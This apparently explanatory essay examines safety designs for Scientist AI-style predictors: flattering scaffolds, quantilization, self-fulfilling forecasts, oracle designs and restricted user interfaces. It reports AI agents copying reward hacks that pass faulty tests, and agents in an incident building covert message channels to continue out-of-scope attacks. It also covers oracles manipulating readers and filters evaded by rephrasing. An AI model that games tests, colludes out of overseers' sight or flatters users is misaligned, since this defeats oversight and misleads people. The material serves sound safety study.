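Switching to the neutral generator greatly reduces flattery if the scaffold sends a random draft, but hardly reduces it if the scaffold sends the draft with the highest predicted rating. A set of 20 drafts from the neutral generator has an 88% chance of including at least one flattering draft, and the ranking tends to pick it.

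In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio noted that an ordinary model trained on human approval keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming after training ends. In an agent built from probability queries, the goal of pleasing the user is a line in the scaffold, so an engineer can find and delete it. This is an advantage over a goal spread across billions of learned weights, but only if someone checks the scaffold.

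### Restraints on the choice

Under requirement 5.19 of the July paper, every selection the scaffold makes outside the predictor, including any choice among candidate outputs, must follow explicit and audited criteria. An auditor could therefore object to the instruction to maximize predicted ratings.

An auditor who only reads the scaffold's code might approve a criterion whose harm is less obvious. "Maximize the probability that the user returns tomorrow" sounds like a measure of usefulness, but the scaffold still sends the flattering reply if it scores 0.6 and the other two score 0.5 and 0.3. The auditor would therefore need to test the scaffold's replies too. Bengio and colleagues describe the requirement as sufficient for their own analysis and leave the rules for more capable agents to future work.

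The requirement also covers cases where more than one answer would be honest. Suppose that if the assistant reports a 10% chance of success, the user makes the podcast half-heartedly in the evenings, and such podcasts succeed 10% of the time. If it reports 25%, the user quits their job, works on the podcast full-time and succeeds 25% of the time. Either number is accurate if the user hears it. A scaffold that favors high ratings would report 25% and still be calibrated. Bengio and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by predicted harm, which might favor 10% here because a user who quits and fails has lost a salary.

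Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent's scaffold can query the AI for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. The safety goal could be that the user isn't left overconfident. If the two outcomes were independent, the flattering reply would score 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, the encouraging one 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the plain one 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the plain reply would score highest by a small margin.

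A high rating and overconfidence probably aren't independent, since overconfident users are likely to be pleased. The figures in the table allow the probability of a high rating without overconfidence to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 for the encouraging reply and from 0.4 to 0.5 for the plain one. The scaffold should therefore query this joint probability directly. Even then, a greater chance of a high rating can make up for a greater risk of overconfidence. If the outcomes were independent, a reply with a 0.9 chance of a high rating and a 0.45 chance of causing overconfidence would score 0.495 and beat the plain one. A fixed limit on the probability of overconfidence prevents this.

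Replacing the company's goal of high ratings may do more good than restraining it. If the scaffold instead maximized the probability that "the user makes a decision about the job that they still endorse in two years", accurate information would usually help. But that proposition is much harder to score than a star rating, and few companies could check the forecasts against results.

For more capable agents, Bengio proposes the joint training described earlier, in which one neural network serves as both the guardrail and the policy, the part that chooses actions. This addresses the 87% problem directly. If the predictor estimates a 0.15 risk that a draft will cause overconfidence, but its uncertainty range includes 0.7, the policy shouldn't learn to favor that draft. Joint training helps less with errors the predictor makes with high confidence.

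Bengio says that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety argument extends to this agent. It would guarantee an exponentially small probability that the AI achieves, of its own accord, a goal that is both harmful and challenging. He calls a goal "challenging" if a neural network with random weights could achieve it only through incredible luck. The podcast example doesn't meet that definition, because a network that picked among the three replies at random would send the flattering one a third of the time. The July paper doesn't prove the guarantee for the agent. Bengio expects such an agent to need about as much computing power as the leading models, more than he says his nonprofit could provide alone.

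Quantilization weakens the search itself. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Taylor proved that for any cost that can't be negative, even one the designers never thought of,

expected cost under quantilization ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

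Take the neutral generator as the base distribution and let q = 0.5. The half of its drafts with the highest predicted ratings consists of all the flattering ones (10% of the total), all the encouraging ones (30%) and some of the plain ones (10%). The scaffold therefore sends the three replies 20%, 60% and 20% of the time, and the probability of overconfidence is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.40.

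This is higher than the 0.25 from sending a random draft, but well below the 0.66 from sending the best-rated of 20. It is within Taylor's bound of 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. With the generator that imitates friends, the top half consists entirely of flattering drafts, so the probability is 0.70 and quantilization doesn't help. Quantilization limits the flattery that selection adds, but doesn't remove flattery already in the base distribution.

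A related rule is to pick at random among the replies that pass a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the encouraging and plain replies both pass, and choosing between them by coin flip gives an average risk of 0.25, compared with 0.40 for always sending the better-rated one. The drawback is that two users with the same plan could get quite different answers.

### Should the predictor remain a tool?

Developers could avoid these problems by not building the loop. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this kind of "tool AI" in May 2012. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A tool AI would likewise calculate which action best serves a goal, then explain its findings and leave the action to a person.

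Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute Karnofsky had criticized, replied the following month. He argued that Google Maps is safe because people can state exactly what makes a route good and can easily see what following it involves. A very capable planner would search a far larger range of plans, and a person might approve its recommendation without understanding what the plan would do.

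Karnofsky's line between tools and agents is even harder to draw for a chat assistant, because the assistant acts by showing words to the user. A strict tool could show an employee all three podcast replies with both sets of probabilities and let them choose. But a company that answers a million messages a day would have a strong incentive to automate that choice.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, generalized this point in a 2016 essay. He argued that competition pushes tools to become agents, because a system that waits for human approval is slower and a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns better than one that can't. Ten years later, Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said the market's demand for agents had been the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI.

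Bengio accepts the commercial part of the argument. He responds to the claim about learning by saying that making the best prediction from existing data and deciding which new data to collect are separate problems. A good predictor can help with that decision by estimating how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty, and a guardrail can reject the harmful experiments. The predictor can also learn from records of what other agents did, without acting itself.

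An assistant could use the same method to choose clarifying questions. If the predictor gives a 0.5 probability that the podcaster already has paying listeners, a truthful yes-or-no answer supplies one bit of information. If the probability is 0.1, the answer supplies only 0.47 bits on average, because it was already likely to be no. The scaffold would also have to account for whether the answer is relevant to the user's prospects.

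On the forum LessWrong, readers of the February 2025 proposal revived the older dispute. Bengio and colleagues had contrasted a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning, with a classifier, which has no such goal. One commenter objected that an AI could classify chess moves by quality and would become a player as soon as someone labeled its outputs "moves".

Another participant answered that training matters more than labels. They argued that training is most likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes in the world, measures them over long periods and gives the system constant feedback. An extreme case would be training a model to raise a company's share price over several years, while training it only on the accuracy of its outputs would be at the safe end of the range. The participant conceded that a scaffold with a feedback loop could still produce dangerous agency, but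 thought it important that developers of an accurate predictor can choose not to build such a scaffold.

The same participant offered a useful test for telling agents from oracles. An agent's outputs are worrying because they change with how people will respond, to bring about the same outcome however they respond. An oracle's outputs depend on a standard such as truth. By this test, the podcast assistant is an agent, even though it only produces text, and the predictor inside it is an oracle. The predictor's 10% estimate doesn't depend on how the user reacts to praise, but the assistant's choice of reply does. If the predictor predicts that a skeptical user will give the flattering reply a low rating, the scaffold switches to a subtler one.

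*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on the same forum, argues that even an honest answer can lead to a dangerous agent. For example, someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a plan that includes building an agent to do it. Given a list of plans, the predictor in LawZero's design might correctly give the highest score to "building an autonomous research agent leads to a cure within 20 years". A scaffold that ranked plans only by the chance of a cure would then recommend building the agent. A safety goal could change the ranking, but only if the predictor foresees the danger and the designers have included it among the harms to avoid.

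Wiblin objected that an oracle is too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio agreed that his agentic version works roughly that way, and said the task is to keep its safety properties by preventing over-optimization. He also said his earlier presentations had focused too much on non-agentic predictors. He doesn't claim that training can stop someone from removing the guardrail and telling the AI to fend for itself, which he regards as a problem for international agreements.

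### What agents learn from their records

What an agent reads while it runs can change its behavior without further training. Vaid (2026) demonstrated this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, where each session that submitted work counted as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. An agent was counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test.

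Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with fixed weights. Seeing an accepted cheat also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

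Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were more likely to cheat on the next, but most of this effect disappeared without the conversation history. Within one conversation, 70% of these agents cheated on the second problem, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

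Lu and Bengio describe a similar process outside a controlled experiment. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, agents that were supposed to work independently on security tests found they could leave notes for one another in a shared package service. When engineers rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents made a new message board out of folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that an attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "Peers doing it. We should continue."

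LawZero's predictor is stateless, meaning it remembers nothing between queries, so it can't carry out a plan of its own that requires memory. The agent lacks this protection because the loop adds each result to x, which serves as the agent's memory. Without this record, the agent would keep trying the dentist's website even though it had no appointments left.

Suppose an agent built from probability queries faces one of Vaid's problems, with the goal "the system accepts this code". Correct code has a 0.02 chance of acceptance. For code that exploits the faulty test, the predictor estimates a 0.6 chance at first, then 0.97 after the shared record shows that such code was accepted. The new estimate is more accurate. Attributing the record to its source doesn't help, because the record is true. The generator also reads the record and can propose the same exploit. If the goal were "the code is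 correct and follows the instructions", the record wouldn't make the scaffold favor the exploit.

Memory can increase flattery in the same way. Suppose 75% of users rate praise highly 95% of the time, and the other 25% do so 35% of the time. For a new user, the probability of a high rating is 0.80, as in the podcast example. If the record shows that the user rated three earlier compliments highly, the probability that they are in the first group rises from 0.75 to 0.98, by Bayes's rule. The probability that they will rate the flattering reply highly then rises from 0.80 to 0.94.

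With a penalty of λ = 0.4, the scaffold would send a new user the encouraging reply, which scores 0.54 against 0.52 for the flattering one. For this user, the flattering reply scores 0.94 − 0.28 = 0.66, while the encouraging reply scores only 0.59 even if its chance of a high rating also rises, from 0.70 to 0.75. The assistant has become more flattering without any change to its weights or rules. Consequence invariance keeps users' reactions out of the predictor's training, but here those reactions influence the assistant through the context. Designers could keep ratings out of the agent's memory, or set a fixed limit on overconfidence that a higher predicted rating can't override.

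Vaid's results also suggest that the record of rejected actions needs careful handling. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all labeled "rejected", and 59 of 172 cheated anyway. A scaffold that blocks a flattering or harmful draft but leaves it in the context could have the same problem, because the generator would read the blocked draft before writing the next one. Deleting such drafts from the agent's context while keeping a copy for auditors might help, but Vaid leaves the effect of removing rejected cheats to future research.

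Warnings worked best when they came early. When a team's record showed one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had labeled the cheat "accepted", compared with 20% if it was unlabeled. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. For the podcast assistant, the equivalent would be to mark a reply as successful only after checking what the user now believes about their chances, not as soon as it gets a high rating.

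## Interfaces that limit what reaches the user

An assistant that only displays answers can affect a user only through what it displays. Designers can therefore reduce its influence by restricting what it can display, even if they don't know which part of the software would have flattered the user. But the assistant then answers fewer questions and explains less.

Suppose someone considering a used car asks whether it will need a major repair within a year, and the predictor gives this a probability of 0.30. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless they come from a named study.) The table lists six ways to pass this answer on to the user.

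| Interface | What the user sees | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded number or abstention | "30%" or "no prediction" | Under 7 bits |
| Fixed list | "Buy", "get an inspection first" or "don't buy" | 1.6 bits |
| Scale of probability words | "Unlikely", from a scale of seven phrases | 2.8 bits |
| Template with slots | "There is a 30% chance of a repair costing over $1,000 within 12 months. For similar cars, the figure is 18%. Main reason: gearbox." | 22 bits |
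| Prose with linked claims | Paragraphs in which every figure and claim links to a scored proposition | Up to 1,000 bits per 1,000 characters |
| Free conversation | Any text, for as many replies as the user wants | 1,000 bits per 1,000 characters |

An interface's width is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages it can show. A whole percentage from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so its width is log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. The template has slots for two percentages, one of eight cost limits, one of four time periods and one of sixteen reasons, for a total width of about 22 bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English prose carries about one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of a text from what came before.

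A short list or a scale of seven phrases conveys fewer bits than a percentage, but both come after the percentage in the table because they show the user words, which have associations that "30%" doesn't.

Width limits influence because an interface with 100 possible messages can produce at most 100 different reactions to a given question. An assistant restricted to percentages can't compose an appeal to a particular buyer's vanity or fear of missing out. But width doesn't measure influence, because it doesn't depend on how much the reactions differ. A fire alarm can empty a building with one bit, while a list of 1,000 random digits carries over 3,000 bits and persuades nobody. Bits also add up over repeated use, so the percentages from 150 questions carry as many bits as one reply of 1,000 characters.

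### A number or nothing

In the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the scaffold releases either a binary fraction with a fixed number of bits or the "no prediction" symbol. With seven bits, it could release 127 different probabilities, about 0.8 percentage points apart.

This interface keeps praise, tone, emphasis and one-sided reasons from reaching the user because it can't display them. It doesn't protect the user from a badly translated question. It also gives the user no reasons or suggestions, such as which part of a car to have checked before buying it.

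Rounding has a drawback too, because a 0.2% risk of a fatal brake failure would appear as 0%. Designers could instead space the values evenly in log-odds. If 128 values covered the range from 0.01% to 99.99%, each step would change the odds by about 16%. The interface could then distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 0.25% risk, but near 50% the steps would be almost 4 percentage points wide.

Users can also infer something from an abstention. If an assistant gives a number for most cars but abstains on one, buyers may conclude that something is wrong with that car.

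### When two answers both come true

A number can influence events even without any accompanying text. Suppose a newspaper asks the AI how likely a run on the local bank is this month and plans to print the answer. If the printed probability is below 0.5, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the true risk is 5%. If it is above 0.5, many rush to withdraw, and the true risk is 85%.

Bengio and colleagues require a released answer q to satisfy the consistency condition

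q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)).

The announced number must equal the predictor's estimate of the risk given that announcement. An announcement of 30% fails because the risk would then be 5%, while 5% and 85% both pass. If 100 towns had such a bank, announcing 5% in all of them would lead to about 5 runs and announcing 85% would lead to about 85, so the forecasts would be calibrated either way.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a smoother example in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once announced. Under the paper's formula, announcing 30% produces a risk of 24.6%, and repeated updates would lower the forecast toward 10%. Announcing 70% produces a risk of 71.8%, and repeated updates would raise the forecast toward 90%. The forecast stays at 60% only if nobody deviates from it.

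Oesterheld and colleagues mainly study how to reward a forecaster. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts earn the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect events. They prove that when forecasts do affect events, for every strictly proper rule there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast earns a better expected score. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

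Scores can also favor the worse of two self-fulfilling answers. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who correctly announces a probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). For the local bank, that is 0.05 for announcing 5% and 0.13 for announcing 85%, so the calm forecast scores better. But if the two self-fulfilling forecasts were 15% and 97%, the penalties would be 0.13 and 0.03. A forecaster trained on this score would then learn to announce 97% and start the run, because the more predictable outcome has the lower expected penalty.

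Consequence invariance keeps this incentive out of the predictor's training, so the scaffold has to choose between 5% and 85%. Under the audited criteria described earlier, it may choose the answer with less predicted harm. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of an election in which voters would elect whichever candidate the AI named, and said the guardrail is meant to handle such cases.

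The guardrail rule settles the bank example if designers have listed a bank run as a harm. Suppose the risk is 8% if the newspaper prints nothing. Announcing 85% would raise the log-odds of a run by 4.2, far above a threshold of 0.5. Announcing 5% would lower them, so the scaffold releases 5%. In an election, people disagree about which outcome is harmful, so using the rule to release the less harmful answer would amount to choosing the winner.

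Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits the least about the future, regardless of consequences. If this means the most uncertain answer, the scaffold would choose 85% over 5% in the bank example, because 85% is closer to 50%, and announcing the run would cause it.

Sometimes releasing any forecast would make it wrong. Suppose the government guarantees deposits if the forecast is 50% or higher, which cuts the risk to 10%, but offers no guarantee if the forecast is lower, which leaves the risk at 60%. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release the number with the smallest error. In whole percentages that is 49%, which is 11 points below the true risk of 60%. Depositors may find "No prediction" more useful than a figure the system knows is too low.

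### Reporting a set of answers

People consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, doesn't object to influence itself. Heitzig objects to letting the system choose between self-fulfilling answers, because a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for making that choice. The paper instead proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, constructed by a rule that leaves nothing to choose.

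For the local bank, the construction starts with 8%, the risk if the oracle doesn't answer. If the oracle announced 8%, the risk would be 5%, so the construction adds 5% to the set. Announcing 5%, or both numbers, also produces a risk of 5%, so the answer is "5% or 8%". Whichever part of this answer depositors act on, the resulting risk is in the set. Heitzig proves that a smallest set with this property always exists, and that it contains only one number when the forecast doesn't affect events.

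The answer leaves out 85%, even though that forecast would also come true. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling number. If seeing both low and high figures makes depositors nervous enough to create a 30% risk, the set becomes 5%, 8%, 30% and 85%. This set is more even-handed, but it gives depositors very little information, and publishing it would raise the risk from 8% to 30%.

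### The counterfactual oracle

Another approach is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an oracle around this idea. They made the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is a highly intelligent agent that cares only about its reward and would manipulate its readers to get more. The design works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that software can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
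2. The oracle writes its answer.
3. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. Software records it, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
4. The rest of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing from influencing readers. It doesn't know in advance whether its answer will be erased, so its best policy is always to forecast accurately what will happen if it is.

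Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on forecasts nobody read, but not on those people read. When people could read a forecast, a company's actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the trained network predicts 6. If people read that forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast that would come true after publication is 10.5.

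Heitzig criticizes this kind of question because its premise is false once anyone reads the answer. For example, when a depositor reads "8% if nobody sees this forecast", the risk is now 5%. The answer is still useful where readers have little effect on the outcome, as with the buyer's car.

The design also has practical limits. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to try the treatment after an erasure, or the software can't score the oracle's answer. People also must not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure, because the original oracle could predict this and forecast a world in which people have read the other oracle's answer.

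LawZero's training method, described earlier, borrows the idea of counterfactual questions but not the reward.

A counterfactual oracle can answer many questions at once and at any length, because the design removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate rather than its opportunity. The design does little to prevent flattery from a separate conversational layer, which would write its reply after the oracle had shut down.

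### A choice from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, removes the opportunity to manipulate users by letting the oracle choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the most extreme version, the list is "yes" and "no". People read the answer, act on it and reward the oracle for that answer alone. If the reward also depended on later questions, the oracle could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

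For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the reward might range from 1 for naming the week's best performer to 0 for naming the worst. The method also works for questions with no obvious correct answer. To find the most promising research project, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

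Splitting an answer between oracles can defeat a limit on message length. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but need to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half separately, each oracle could supply part of a dangerous message and gain from its effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend breaking a question into parts that people can verify one at a time.

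Self-fulfilling answers are a problem here too, because people read every answer. If investors buy whichever stock the oracle names, the oracle determines which stock does best. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle has given it.

Limiting the car buyer's assistant to "buy", "get an inspection first" and "don't buy" keeps flattering prose from reaching the buyer. But whoever writes the options can still bias the advice. If a car dealer runs the assistant, the list might be "buy now" and "buy with an extended warranty". The best answer may also be missing from the list, just as it may be missing from the generator's candidates. Adding a "none of these" option barely increases the interface's width, and at least lets the assistant indicate that the buyer should look elsewhere.

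### A fixed scale of probability words

Some people find words easier to use than percentages, but when the words are chosen freely, people can mean very different odds by the same phrase. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote it, asked his colleagues what odds they'd had in mind when they agreed to the phrase. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

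Official scales now assign a probability range to each phrase. The table compares five levels from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) scale with those in the US intelligence community's 2015 standard for analysts.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
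| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

The buyer's 30% is "unlikely" on both the intelligence analysts' scale and the climate scientists' scale. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the first but "about as likely as not" on the second, so an assistant has to say which scale it uses.

The IPCC's ranges also overlap. A writer can correctly call a 5% chance either "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and so can pick the phrase the reader would prefer. The US ranges meet only at their edges, so ordinary code can look up the phrase instead of a language model choosing it.

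Readers don't automatically adopt an official scale for probability phrases. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues surveyed people in 24 countries, who interpreted the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

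Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the US scale on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). Without guidance, participants' interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Putting the ranges in a pop-up note or a table one click away didn't help much.

A fixed scale stops the assistant from adjusting its wording to the user's hopes, but it still needs numbers beside the words, because information is lost without them. On the US scale, a 56% chance and a 79% chance are both "likely", though a buyer might reasonably treat them differently.

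### Templates with slots

A template puts the numbers into sentences that people wrote in advance. A car buyer, for example, learns the chance of an expensive repair, the figure for similar cars and the main reason for concern. The assistant can't add that the car "has real character", because the template has no slot for such a comment.

Templates can still be slanted. One that begins "Good news!" would flatter every user, but always in the same words, so it couldn't adapt to what a particular user wants to hear. An auditor could read all of a company's 50 templates in an afternoon, but couldn't read a million conversations. The choice of slots also needs the same scrutiny as a fixed list of propositions.

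Research on turning data into text supports this approach for routine reports. In *Choosing words in computer-generated weather forecasts* (2005), Ehud Reiter and colleagues found that human forecasters used the same words for different conditions, so they gave their forecast generator consistent rules for turning data into words. Forecast users preferred its texts to human-written ones, partly because of the word choice.

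Sam Wiseman and colleagues compared templates with neural networks in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017), using statistics from basketball games. A simple template program reported the figures almost perfectly, while the best neural networks got roughly a quarter of theirs wrong. Language models have improved enormously since, so the size of that gap is out of date. Templates still have the advantage that their figures are correct as long as the code copies them into the right slots.

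However, the template is rigid. If the buyer asks "Would it matter less if I only drive on weekends?", the system can't reply using the template unless its designers anticipated the question. The scaffold could add the new condition to the context and fill in the template again. That would answer this question, but not a request to explain how a gearbox fails.

### Prose with linked claims

A wider design lets a language model write the reply but links every figure and factual claim to a proposition that the predictor has scored. The buyer might read "Gearboxes in this model often fail after 100,000 miles" and click to see the exact proposition, the context and the probability. The model could write placeholders for the numbers, and ordinary code could fill them in, so that the model never copies a figure itself. The links add a visible record to the checks on drafted sentences described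 earlier.

Existing assistants that cite web pages show how such links can fail. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have less reliable citations. The products are old, but a link to a scored proposition could fail in the same way. For example, the sentence "this gearbox is a known weak point" might link only to the proposition that two owners reported problems.

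Links can also increase trust without giving the reader better information. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding et al., 2025) found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Trust fell among people who checked the citations. The scaffold should therefore use the predictor to check whether each sentence follows from its linked proposition, instead of relying on users to check the links.

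Linked prose is far more useful than a template because it can explain a gearbox and respond to the buyer's situation. But the language model still controls the order, the emphasis and any sentences that make no claim. An interface could show unlinked sentences in gray or limit their number. Banning them would remove flattery, but also sympathy and transitions.

Free conversation does not even require links. It can handle almost any request, but it allows all the conversational effects that the earlier experiments measured. Keeping the proposition and its probability on screen throughout the chat would at least let the buyer compare "you'll be fine" with a 30% chance of a major repair.

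### LawZero's rules for public access

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed restricting what the public may ask the Scientist AI, whereas the designs above restrict outputs. Users could ask questions only in factual syntax, and they could not ask how agents would behave. Another instance of the Scientist AI would filter out questions about agents' behavior and questions whose answers are likely to cause significant harm. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that the two constraints on users may be enough to make a public interface safe.

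Their example of a forbidden question is what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to synthesize LSD. The question is phrased as a factual one, but a good answer would give the user instructions in place of the expert. Similar questions could make the predictor imitate a skilled hacker or a charming salesperson.

The filter is still necessary, because people can often rephrase a question about an agent, such as a chemist, to leave the agent out, as in "Which reaction produces this compound?" Someone could also extract long instructions through a series of yes-or-no questions that each look harmless, so the filter would need to consider the series as a whole. A filter with the same weights as the instance that answers will probably share some of its blind spots. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should decide how much risk the filter accepts for each kind of harm.

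Read strictly, the ban on questions about agents excludes much of what people want to know:

- whether a landlord will return a deposit
- how a sister would react to an apology
- what a good lawyer would do about a contract
- whether voters will approve a new school

It would also exclude the bank run, since a run consists of depositors' decisions. Business forecasts depend on what customers do, and one of Fornasiere and colleagues' own examples of a useful question, whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions, depends on how drivers and companies respond.

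The rule therefore needs a narrower reading. It could ban questions about an agent's next action or words but allow questions about the combined result of many people's behavior. That reading would allow the questions about the bank run, the policy and the business forecast. It would still exclude the questions about the lawyer and the sister. The user could instead ask whether a particular clause is enforceable, but the question about the sister's reaction has no such substitute, and advice about other people is a large part of what users want from a chat assistant.

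The requirement to use factual syntax also has a drawback when users want to know what critics say about a film or what most doctors recommend, because the accurate answer to either question is a report of communication acts. Ordinary search could handle these requests, but without the predictor's probabilities.

### Pasting the number into a chatbot

The main practical objection to a narrow interface is that people will use other software to expand its answers. The buyer sees "30%", wants to know what to do, and pastes it into an ordinary chatbot with a photo of the car. The chatbot writes 1,000 characters of encouragement. A company could automate this for millions of customers. The narrow interface would then have moved the flattery into software that its designers don't control.

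A product that combines the predictor with a chatbot may never show the probability on screen, in which case the user can't notice that the prose is more optimistic than the estimate justifies. Users who paste the probability into a chatbot themselves know what the estimate was.

A license for the predictor can bind companies more easily than individual users. It could require companies to show the proposition, the context and the probability beside any text based on them. A digital signature would let customers check that nobody had altered these three items, but not whether the surrounding text was fair. The license also wouldn't bind a user who copies the number by hand.

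Designers could also give people less reason to paste the answer into a chatbot. Suppose 60% of users who get a bare number take it to a chatbot, which leaves 40% of them overconfident, compared with 10% of those who stop at the number. Then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 28% of all users end up overconfident. Suppose a template that includes reasons leaves 12% of those who stop there overconfident, but only 20% go on to the chatbot. Then the total is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.12 = about 18%. The template shows users more than the number does and is slightly more misleading on its own, yet it leaves fewer people overconfident. Designers should therefore judge an interface by what users believe after everything they do with the answer. Measuring that would take an experiment that follows users to the chatbot.

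The predictor can also account for readers pasting its forecasts into chatbots. In the consistency condition, do(announce q) covers all the effects of releasing q, including what chatbots later write about it. If the newspaper's readers would paste a 5% forecast into chatbots that exaggerate danger, the predictor's estimate of the probability of a bank run should reflect that. The scaffold can then withhold the number or release it with an explanation, although the estimate will only be as good as the data on how people use such forecasts.

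The objection is weakest where no person needs a reply. A guardrail passes its probability to code that compares it with a threshold, and a bank's fraud system can hold a payment in the same way. These uses don't need prose, so a narrow interface barely limits them.
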